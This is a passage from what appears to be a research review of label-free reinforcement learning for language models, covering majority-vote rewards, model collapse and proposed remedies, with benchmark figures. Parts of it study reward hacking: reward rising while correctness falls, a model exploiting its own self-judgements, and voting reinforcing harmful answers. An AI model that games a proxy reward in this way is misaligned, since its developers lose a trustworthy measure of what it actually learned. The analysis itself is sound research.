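Sampling more completions may make collapse happen sooner, because a larger vote picks the model's most likely answer more consistently, while a smaller vote sometimes rewards a different answer and slows the increase in the most likely answer's probability. Wang and colleagues found that larger groups made accuracy steadier on AMC, so the effect may depend on how often the most likely answer is correct.

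He et al. attribute the 20-step collapse to stale votes. The software takes all 64 votes first and then updates the model on one problem at a time, so the later updates use votes from an earlier version of the model. However, this setting also makes 64 updates per step, or 1,280 in 20 steps, so the model may have collapsed early simply because it had trained more.

The most stable combination of settings lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. Nearly every setting tried eventually failed, including those for the certainty rewards. Self-certainty was an exception in some tests, staying stable with any number of completions but hardly improving the model.

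Advice about temperature doesn't carry over from maths to code. In He and colleagues' maths experiments, a temperature of 1.2 delayed collapse for three of the four certainty rewards. In Jin and colleagues' code experiments, all four rewards led to lower final accuracy at 1.2 (11.0% to 12.1%) than at 0.8 (12.8% to 13.4%).

### Correct answers disappear first

Average accuracy on a benchmark can hold steady even as the model stops solving some problems it used to solve. To track these losses, Lin and colleagues recorded which answer won the vote on each problem throughout test-time training. They also computed a *flip rate*, the share of recent steps at which a problem's winning answer changed. A high flip rate means several answers are still competing.

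For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and in 3.3% after the flip rate fell. The 3.3% figure must describe problems where training was going wrong, because the model still solved about half the benchmark. On the problems that ended up damaged or unsolved, the correct answer won about 58% of votes early in training and almost none in the last third. Lin and colleagues use the term *correct-answer extinction window* for the period when the correct answer can still win. The window covered about the first third of training on MATH-500 and closed sooner on the harder AIME problems.

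Lin and colleagues found that the model's performance on a problem rarely recovered once training had damaged it, and a short calculation shows why. If 3.3% of completions are correct, a group of 64 contains about two correct ones, which cannot outvote a dominant wrong answer. Only 32 of the completions go into the update, and about a third of the time none of those 32 would be correct. In those cases, there would be no correct completion to reward even with an answer key.

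Some of the decline in the correct answer's share of votes comes from how the problems were chosen. All of them ended badly, so that share had to be low by the end. The timing is better evidence, because the flip rate, which can be measured without an answer key, fell before the benchmark average visibly dropped. But the flip rate also falls when a model settles on the right answer, so a developer who stopped training whenever votes settled would lose good updates along with bad ones.

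The remedy they propose, TTRL-Guard, uses this record to change the training in three ways:

- It gives a problem less weight while its winning answer keeps changing, so that the model commits more slowly.
- During the same period, it gives a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes.
- It randomly skips updates on problems where answers once competed but one now dominates, up to a quarter of all problems per step.

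None of these changes requires knowing the right answer, so they can also protect a wrong runner-up or hold back a correct favourite. The threshold for losing answers is also fairly high. In the earlier example, 113 got 14 of 64 votes but would need 16.

The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500.

| Model | Untrained | Majority vote | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
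| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.3 | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3 | 57.6 | 59.7 |

For the Llama model, the share of damaged problems also fell from 60.2% to 28.0%, which is more direct evidence that the method works as designed. The accuracy gains are less certain. Two thirds of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's improvement over plain voting came from AIME 2025, where its score rose from 15.6% to 24.1%, a gain of two to three questions. On the Llama model, a competing method, SCOPE, scored slightly higher, at 29.6%.

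### Lost diversity and false confidence

Sharpening can raise a model's accuracy and still make it less useful. For example, a model might give its most likely answer a probability of 60% on each of 100 questions. That answer is right on 60 of them, and on the other 40 the correct answer has a probability of 20%. If training raises the most likely answer to 100% on every question, the average accuracy of a single sample rises from 44% to 60%, but the model can no longer produce a correct answer to the other 40 questions, however many times it is sampled.

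| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one completion | 44% | 60% |
| Questions with at least one correct completion in 32 | Nearly 100% | 60% |
| Average vote share of the favourite | 60% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the favourite | 60% | 60% |

After training, a single completion is right more often, but sampling more doesn't help, because every completion for a question gives the same answer. The vote share of the most common answer matched accuracy exactly before training and now overstates it by 40 percentage points. Training didn't change the most common answer to any question, so all of this can happen before any visible collapse.

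Jin and colleagues' certainty rewards produced a similar loss of diversity. One of them rewards a large gap between the two most probable tokens. With that reward, the chance of solving an AIME 2024 problem at least once in 32 attempts fell from 76.7% to 60.0% between steps 80 and 105. Across the four certainty rewards, the average negative log-probability per token dropped from 1.05 to between 0.10 and 0.21 by step 100, which means the typical probability of a chosen token rose from about 35% to between 81% and 90%. With real tests as the reward, the average negative log-probability was still 0.92, equivalent to a probability of about 40%.

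Certainty also became a worse substitute reward as training continued, because it distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones less well. Jin and colleagues compared the certainty of correct and incorrect programs after 105 steps. Certainty separated the two better in the model trained with real tests than in the models trained on certainty, which had become more certain about both.

This damage can outlast the faulty reward. Jin and colleagues took models trained on self-certainty and trained them for 40 more steps with real tests. The model reached 15.1% when they switched at step 50, about the same as training with tests from the beginning (15.4%), but 12.5% when they switched at step 80 and 12.0% at step 105. When a model's completions are nearly identical, the new reward can't distinguish much between them. The token-entropy model recovered much better, reaching 14.8% from step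 105, so a narrow output distribution doesn't always prevent recovery.

High diversity doesn't show that a model is safe from failure either. Rahman and colleagues trained models on eight maths problems with true rewards and used GPT-4o to group their completions by reasoning strategy. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct kept more varied strategies than the Qwen models, but it improved less on new problems. Using OpenAI's o3 as a second judge, the researchers found that Llama's reasoning supported its final answer less often, even when that answer was right. Llama's lead in diversity disappeared when they counted only completions whose reasoning supported the answer. These measurements used eight prompts at a time and relied on judge models, with only a small human check.

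### Harmful requests

The majority reward strengthens a model's most common response, including its response to harmful requests. Suppose the software counts a refusal as one possible answer. Voting then makes a model that refuses a harmful request in 45 of 64 completions refuse more reliably, but it makes a model that gives the same harmful answer in 45 of 64 less safe, because it rewards that answer.

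Both outcomes can weaken the model's reasoning, because the habit of giving a stock reply can carry over to questions that need working out. The reward rises in all these cases, so a developer would have to measure refusals and reasoning separately, before and after training, to know which way the model had changed.

### Whether collapse is inevitable

He et al. call collapse inevitable, which is a stronger claim than their experiments support. An agreement reward does not require answers to be correct, and nearly all their runs on a large set of problems failed if training went on long enough. But the time to failure ranged from a few steps to about 1,000, and some runs ran out of training signal before they could fail.

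Those runs used very few problems. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on random subsets of between 32 and 16,384 DAPO problems. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the reward rose while correctness fell. They repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds. None of the 32-problem runs collapsed, and all of the 512-problem runs did.

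One explanation, from Shafayat et al., is that a model's answers to a small set of problems soon become unanimous, so training stops changing the model before it learns to give the same answer to every problem. With a large set, they argue, new problems keep up the pressure to agree. New problems can't be essential, though, because the 512-problem runs went through the same problems about 37 times and still failed. He et al. propose that a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the 32-problem model had a KL divergence of 0.057 from the starting model, about half that of the 512-problem model. The two explanations are compatible, since a model that no longer receives a training signal stops changing.

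This protection helps test-time training on a small benchmark. In a study by He and colleagues, training on 40 AMC problems did not cause a collapse, and it also improved accuracy on AIME 2024. Zuo and colleagues had found that a single completion from a trained model could beat a majority vote by the starting model, but Shafayat and colleagues found only limited gains when they compared majority votes before and after training. In code, training on 279 LiveCodeBench problems with certainty rewards only delayed the shortening until about step 70.

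He and colleagues also compared training for one pass through each of four sets of about 8,000 to 56,000 problems. Training on the largest two showed clear signs of collapse. At 64 problems per step, a pass takes about 125 steps for the smallest set and 875 for the largest, so training on the larger sets may have failed only because the runs were longer.

The starting model matters at least as much as the data. Under majority voting on DAPO, reward accuracy collapsed by step 40 for the base model Llama-3.1-8B and was near zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. It stayed above 80% throughout for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already trained on long chains of reasoning. Larger models did not last longer. Qwen3-1.7B-Base outlasted Qwen3-4B-Base, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama variant outlasted its 8-billion-parameter version by about 40 steps.

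Rahman and colleagues found similar differences with 1,024 training problems per model. They used the answer key to remove problems that a model always or never solved in 16 attempts, so each model had solved every remaining problem at least once. Even so, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra mathematical pretraining, improved and stayed stable under majority voting on both maths and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on maths as its reward rose, although Zuo and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both improved the same model by training it on the test questions. Self-certainty failed in every setting, and on maths even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B broke down after about 200 steps.

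Rahman and colleagues tested whether preparation causes this difference by varying the training that came before the votes. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 maths problems, using either full chains of reasoning or only the final solutions. Majority voting then produced substantial gains for the model trained on the reasoning, but not for the one trained only on solutions. Pretraining on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text made the gains larger, but could not replace the chains of reasoning. This is the most direct evidence that a model's preparation affects whether voting works, though it comes from one small model and one subject. The chains had also been filtered for correct final answers, so the process relied on true labels before the voting began.

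He and colleagues use these differences between models to forecast how much each will gain from ordinary training with true rewards. Their *model collapse step* is the first step of majority-vote training at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. Reward accuracy can fall that low only when nearly every completion gives the same wrong answer as the rest of its group. Among seven Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, those that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024 from training with true rewards. With settings chosen to speed up the failure, the seven models collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. Finding these steps took an estimated 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for a full training run of every model.

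Seven models is a small sample, and because the gap between 22 and 112 is large, the measure may mostly separate weak candidates from strong ones. Computing reward accuracy also requires an answer key, although He et al. describe the measure as needing no true answers.

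## Keeping a wrong majority from reinforcing itself

Stopping early or training on only a few problems limits the damage from a wrong majority, but training still rewards the wrong answer. Sampling more completions per problem helps only when the majority was wrong by chance. Researchers have tried to weaken or overturn wrong majorities by reweighting the completions they already have, producing different ones, or using outside evidence.

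We can compare the remedies on the earlier question of how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. Suppose that seven of ten completions give the obvious answer, 3, while two give the correct answer, 4, and one gives 6. Under majority voting, the completions that answer 3 have an advantage of +0.3 and the others have −0.7. A remedy succeeds on this example if it gives the answer 4 a higher reward than the answer 3.

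### Reweighting the same completions

Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, train on every answer in the group instead of only the winner. Their software treats each answer in turn as the label, computes the GRPO update for it, and combines the updates with weights that increase with vote share. It makes two further changes:

- If even the leading answer has very few votes, every completion gets a reward of 0 and a fixed penalty, which pushes the model away from all of them.
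- Each prompt has a fixed weight, which is higher if the starting model's completions agreed more.

If the weights equal the vote shares, this is the same as rewarding vote share directly. On the circle question, the advantages are +0.16 for 3, −0.34 for 4 and −0.44 for 6, so the update still reinforces the misconception. The penalty applies only if the developer sets a very high threshold, and the prompt weight makes this update stronger than one for a question with a narrow majority. The paper's abstract describes RESTRAIN as penalising overconfident completions, but the explicit penalty falls only on groups with low agreement, so it helps with weak majorities but doesn't correct confident mistakes.

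The benchmark results are still strong. Yu and colleagues used RESTRAIN to train Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 DAPO problems without the answers. The model averaged 51.0% over six benchmarks, compared with 42.2% for TTRL and 51.4% for training on true answers. RESTRAIN came this close to true answers largely because of MMLU-STEM, a multiple-choice test of science and technology, where it scored 7.2 points higher. On the four maths benchmarks, it averaged 46.1%, compared with 49.0% for true answers. On a Llama-based model, OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base, RESTRAIN again scored between the two, with 35.8% compared with 30.6% for TTRL and 39.6% for true answers.

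Wang and colleagues designed their method, PC-Dr.DPO, for votes that go wrong by chance. It pairs completions that match the label with completions that don't, and trains the model to prefer the matching ones with a form of DPO. When the vote share is low, the method puts more weight on pairs that the model already ranks the same way as the label, which tends to make the update smaller. Suppose the model prefers the matching completion with a probability of 0.6 in one pair and 0.4 in another. With a base setting of 1, the pair at 0.6 gets 79% of the weight when the vote share is 0.3, but 64% when it is 0.7. The method therefore tends to make a larger update when a wrong answer wins 70% of the vote than when it wins 30%.

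The reweighting also has no effect on the first gradient step after each vote. At that point the model is identical to its reference, so every pair has a probability of 0.5 and all pairs count equally. The vote share can affect training only if the software takes several steps before voting again.

PC-Dr.DPO also changes the vote, scoring each completion by how much the last update raised its log-probability. It adds up the scores for each answer and uses the answer with the highest total as the label. If the last update favoured the wrong answer, 3, completions that answer 3 will probably have positive scores and 3 will win again. The correct answer could win if training on other questions had made it more likely and 3 less likely.

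Another part of the method could preserve the misconception. Once all the completions for a question agree, the software stores them. If a later vote picks a different answer, the software discards that vote and trains the model to reproduce the stored completions. If all the completions had answered 3 and the model then learned to answer 4, this training would push it back towards 3.

Across 30 settings (five models on six benchmarks), PC-Dr.DPO beat the strongest of three other label-free methods, including TTRL, in 18, tied in four and lost in six. Every method collapsed in the other two. Many of the wins were small. On AMC, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 45.8% with PC-Dr.DPO, 44.8% with TTRL, and 44.6% with PC-Dr.DPO when ordinary votes replaced the scores.

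*Beyond Majority Voting* introduces SCOPE, which gives a vote more weight if the model was more certain while generating that completion. SCOPE averages certainty over the tokens in each reasoning step and then over the steps, so a long easy step counts no more than a short hard one. The answer 4 would win on the circle question only if its two completions had more than 3.5 times the average certainty of the seven that answer 3. That seems unlikely when the model gives the wrong answer with high certainty.

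SCOPE also splits the completions into subgroups and labels each subgroup by a separate vote among completions drawn at random, with replacement, from the whole group. If each draw had eight completions of equal certainty, the correct answer, 4, would outvote 3 in about 3% of draws. It would then occasionally earn a reward, but 3 would still earn far more.

Qwen3-8B averaged 62.2% on four maths benchmarks with SCOPE and 58.2% with TTRL. SCOPE also raised label accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 25.4% to 30.7%, but more than two thirds of the labels were still wrong.

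EVOL-RL keeps the majority vote and adds a reward for novel reasoning. A new argument for 3 can earn this bonus as easily as a new argument for 4, so the misconception keeps its advantage unless the bonus for unusual answers outweighs the vote. *Beyond Majority Voting* tested EVOL-RL as a baseline on Qwen3-8B, where it averaged 58.2%, the same as TTRL. It scored 5.9 points lower than TTRL on AIME 2024 and one to three points higher on the other three benchmarks. These results may understate EVOL-RL, since researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the baselines.

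### Producing different completions

A misconception may depend on how a question is worded, so Co-rewarding also samples answers to a rephrased version. In He and colleagues' formula for one variant, a completion earns one point for matching the majority answer to the original question and another for matching the majority answer to the rephrased one.

If 3 wins both votes, completions that answer 3 earn 2 points and those that give the correct answer, 4, earn none. If rephrasing makes the problem clearer and 4 wins the second vote, completions with either answer earn 1 point, so the reward favours neither. Rephrasing may also change the correct answer, for instance by having the small circle roll along a straight line.

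How Co-rewarding compares with TTRL varies between experiments. *Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used Co-rewarding as a baseline, with the larger Qwen3-32B rephrasing the questions. Over eight benchmarks, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 30.6% with Co-rewarding and 27.8% with TTRL, while Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 50.2% with either method. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Qwen3-8B scored 5.7 points lower with Co-rewarding than with TTRL.

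Du and colleagues' own method keeps the question and changes the model:

1. The current policy writes 16 completions.
2. A temporary copy of the policy takes one training step that makes its most confident tokens less likely.
3. The copy writes 16 more completions.
4. The software calculates each answer's vote share in both sets, $p_0$ and $p_1$, and takes as the label the answer with the highest harmonic mean, $2p_0p_1/(p_0+p_1)$.

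The harmonic mean is low if either share is low, so a winning answer needs support in both sets. On the circle question, the answer 3 starts with 70% and the answer 4 with 20%. If the altered copy gives them 30% and 50%, 3 still wins, by 0.42 to 0.29. The answer 4 can win only if the altered copy's share for 3 falls to about 20% or less. If that share fell to 10%, 4 would need only 16% of the altered copy's completions. One training step would therefore have to weaken the misconception a great deal without damaging the reasoning that leads to 4.

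Even then, completions that match the original majority earn 0.5, so that they aren't punished too harshly. If 4 became the label, the advantages among the original ten completions would be +0.45 for 4, −0.05 for 3 and −0.55 for 6. This passes the test, but the update would barely discourage the misconception.

After two passes through about 14,000 DAPO problems, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 50.9% with this method, compared with 50.2% for TTRL and 53.5% for training on true answers. The two-stage vote seems to contribute little of the gain. When Du and colleagues replaced only this vote with an ordinary majority vote, the average over five benchmarks fell from 56.3% to 56.0%. Training on both sets of completions from the start, instead of waiting until the model's answers became more consistent, lowered the average to 53.4%. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method corrects little when both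 sets share a strong bias.

Votes from different models are more independent than votes from two versions of the same model, but their errors are still substantially correlated. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlate across questions. The average correlation was 0.68 between repeated samples from one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 between models from different developers.

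Liu's main result is about selecting answers, not training. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem, and a panel of other models solved the same problems independently. The candidate with the most support from the panel was right on 56.7% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 36.7% for a vote among the 12 candidates. On GPQA-Diamond, the panel raised accuracy only from 33.3% to 35.9%.

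If only one model in a panel of four tends to give a particular wrong answer, the others can outvote it. If each of the four has a 70% chance of giving that answer, it gets at least three votes about 65% of the time, even if the models answer independently. Liu found that four models all gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of MATH-500 problems, 3.0% of GPQA-Diamond, 4.0% of OlympiadBench and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro. In one physics problem about a particle accelerator, all four set up the calculation the same way and got 2,500 revolutions, while the reference answer was 3,536.

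Liu also ran a small training experiment. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 grade-school problems, and Liu fine-tuned it on solutions that matched a chosen label. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for this model and a larger one.

| Source of labels | 1.5B model, MATH-500 | 1.5B model, GSM8K | 7B model, MATH-500 | 7B model, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
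| The model's own majority | +1.5 | −2.3 | +9.0 | +3.7 |
| Three other models | +4.5 | −1.3 | +8.5 | +5.7 |
| True answers | +5.5 | +0.3 | +10.5 | +1.7 |

On MATH-500, the smaller model improved more with votes from other models than with its own, but the larger model did not. Each figure comes from one run, and on GSM8K the larger model did worse with true answers than with either kind of vote, so small differences may be noise. The labels also stayed fixed, so the experiment doesn't test whether a mixed panel prevents errors from growing over repeated rounds.

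RLCCF does use votes across models in reinforcement learning. He and colleagues' formula multiplies each model's votes by the number of votes for that model's most common answer, which gives consistent models more influence. Suppose one model splits its ten votes as in the example, and two others each give four votes to 4 and scatter the rest. A plain count favours 4 by ten votes to seven. With the weights, 3 scores 7 × 7 = 49, while 4 scores 7 × 2 + 4 × 4 + 4 × 4 = 46. The weighted vote therefore selects 3, the most consistent model's answer, even though 4 is correct and won the plain count.

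### Adding outside evidence

Liao and colleagues use a code interpreter to weight the vote. A separate language model translates each completion's reasoning into a short Python program, and the interpreter runs it. If the output matches the completion's answer, that completion gets five votes instead of one.

This works best for arithmetic mistakes. If seven completions reach the same wrong answer through a slip in calculation, their programs may return a different number and fail the check. If the two correct completions pass, their answer wins by ten votes to seven. But a single false pass would give the wrong answer 11 votes, and it would win. If each wrong completion had a 10% chance of passing, at least one of the seven would pass about half the time. If each passing completion counted for ten votes instead of five, the correct answer would still win after one false pass, but not after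 two.

The circle question is harder because the mistake is in the choice of calculation, which the interpreter doesn't check. A typical argument for 3 divides the large circle's circumference by the small one's, and a program that does this correctly returns 3. If every completion passes, 3 wins by 35 votes to 10, a bigger lead in votes than before.

Tool-checked voting beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of five models and three maths benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 15.8% with TTRL and 20.8% with tool-checked voting. Accuracy was 18.3% when the checking model judged the solutions without running code, and 16.7% when the trained model checked its own solutions with code. The checking model solves only 1.7% of these problems, so it probably contributes coding skill more than mathematical knowledge.

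The checks changed the winning answer on 5.4% of AIME 2024 questions and 12.9% of MATH-500 questions. Liao and colleagues had found a wrong majority on 80.8% of AIME 2024 questions, so the checks must have left most of the wrong majorities in place.

Tool checks produced a much larger gain on the Knights and Knaves logic puzzles than on maths. A language model turned each solution into logical constraints, and the Z3 solver checked them. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 78.5%, compared with 48.6% after plain majority voting. But a solver that can settle the puzzle is a verifier, so this experiment doesn't test training without one.

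JURY-RL goes further by requiring a formal proof of the voted answer. The proof checker's result doesn't depend on how many samples agree, but a person or model first has to translate the question into formal language. If the translation captures how the circle rolls, 3 has no valid proof. If it only divides one circumference by the other, 3 is provable. With a correct translation, the proof checker is again a verifier, and the vote only selects the answer to check. Rejecting 3 doesn't show that 4 is correct, so the method needs another way to reward 4.

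CoVerRL trains a verifier alongside the model that writes the answers. This restores an independent check only if the verifier learns from something other than which answers that model gives most often. A verifier trained only on the votes for the circle question would learn to accept 3. A verifier might still reject 3 if training on other questions had taught it to spot this kind of faulty reasoning.

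He et al. tested a simpler form of self-verification on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base trained on 4,000 puzzles, with each model judging whether its own solutions were correct. Both reached higher accuracy than when the reward was certainty, measured as the average log-probability of the tokens. The models exploited their own judgements for a time, and reward accuracy dipped around step 200, but it then recovered and stayed above 50% while the true reward kept rising. The experiment didn't include majority voting.

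Because the model judges each solution separately, a wrong answer gains no advantage from being common. If seven of ten Countdown solutions miss the target in the same way, a correct check rejects all seven. But Countdown suits this approach unusually well, since finding a solution requires a search and checking one takes only a little arithmetic. On the circle question, recognising the right answer takes much the same insight as finding it, so a model that believes the answer is 3 would probably approve it.

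A simple program can also check Countdown solutions perfectly, so a developer wouldn't need the model's judgement. He et al. argue that outside checks stay reliable as the model changes. That is true of a calculator or a proof checker, but not necessarily of a model that judges itself. Even on this easy checking task, Qwen3-1.7B-Base succeeded with only one of two verification prompts. The version trained to follow instructions worked with both, and improved from slightly over 60% to more than 80%.

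### Uneven baselines and short runs

Majority voting is the most common baseline for these methods, but its score varies between experiments. The clearest example is two papers that both trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 DAPO problems and tested it on MATH-500, with the same number of samples and the same temperature.

| Training | Yu and colleagues | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 47.4 |
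| Majority vote | 76.3 | 74.4 |
| The paper's own method | 83.0 | 74.8 |
| True answers | 85.0 | 76.8 |

RESTRAIN scored higher than Du and colleagues did with true answers, so the difference between 83.0% and 74.8% can't come from the two remedies alone. Comparing each remedy with its own baseline is fairer and still favours RESTRAIN, which gained 6.7 points compared with 0.4. But the same remedy could produce a larger gain in a setting that leaves more room for improvement. Du and colleagues did not test RESTRAIN because its code had not been released.

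The baselines are closer when models train on the test questions. The next table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with majority voting and with each remedy.

| Remedy | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | 16.5 → 22.5 | 72.6 → 76.9 |
| Tool-checked votes | 15.8 → 20.8 | 73.0 → 74.6 |
| Dual Consensus | 17.0 → 17.7 | 72.9 → 74.5 |

SCOPE did at least as well as tool checks here, although it uses no outside evidence. On AIME 2024, its six-point gain is about two questions, and its lead over tool checks is about half a question. The comparison also can't show which remedy would work better when the samples share a misconception, because sharpening alone can raise average accuracy.

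Few of the runs were long enough to show whether a remedy prevents collapse or only delays it. Du and colleagues trained for about 220 updates (28,000 problems, counting repeats), whereas He and colleagues' most stable run with majority voting failed only after about 1,000 updates. Wang and colleagues report final rather than peak accuracy, so their results reflect late failures. By that measure, PC-Dr.DPO collapsed on AIME 2025 with two of its five models.

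A more direct test would train a model with each remedy on questions where a large majority starts out wrong and count how many labels become correct. A good starting set would be the 32 such problems from He and colleagues, all of which ended up with wrong labels under plain majority voting.
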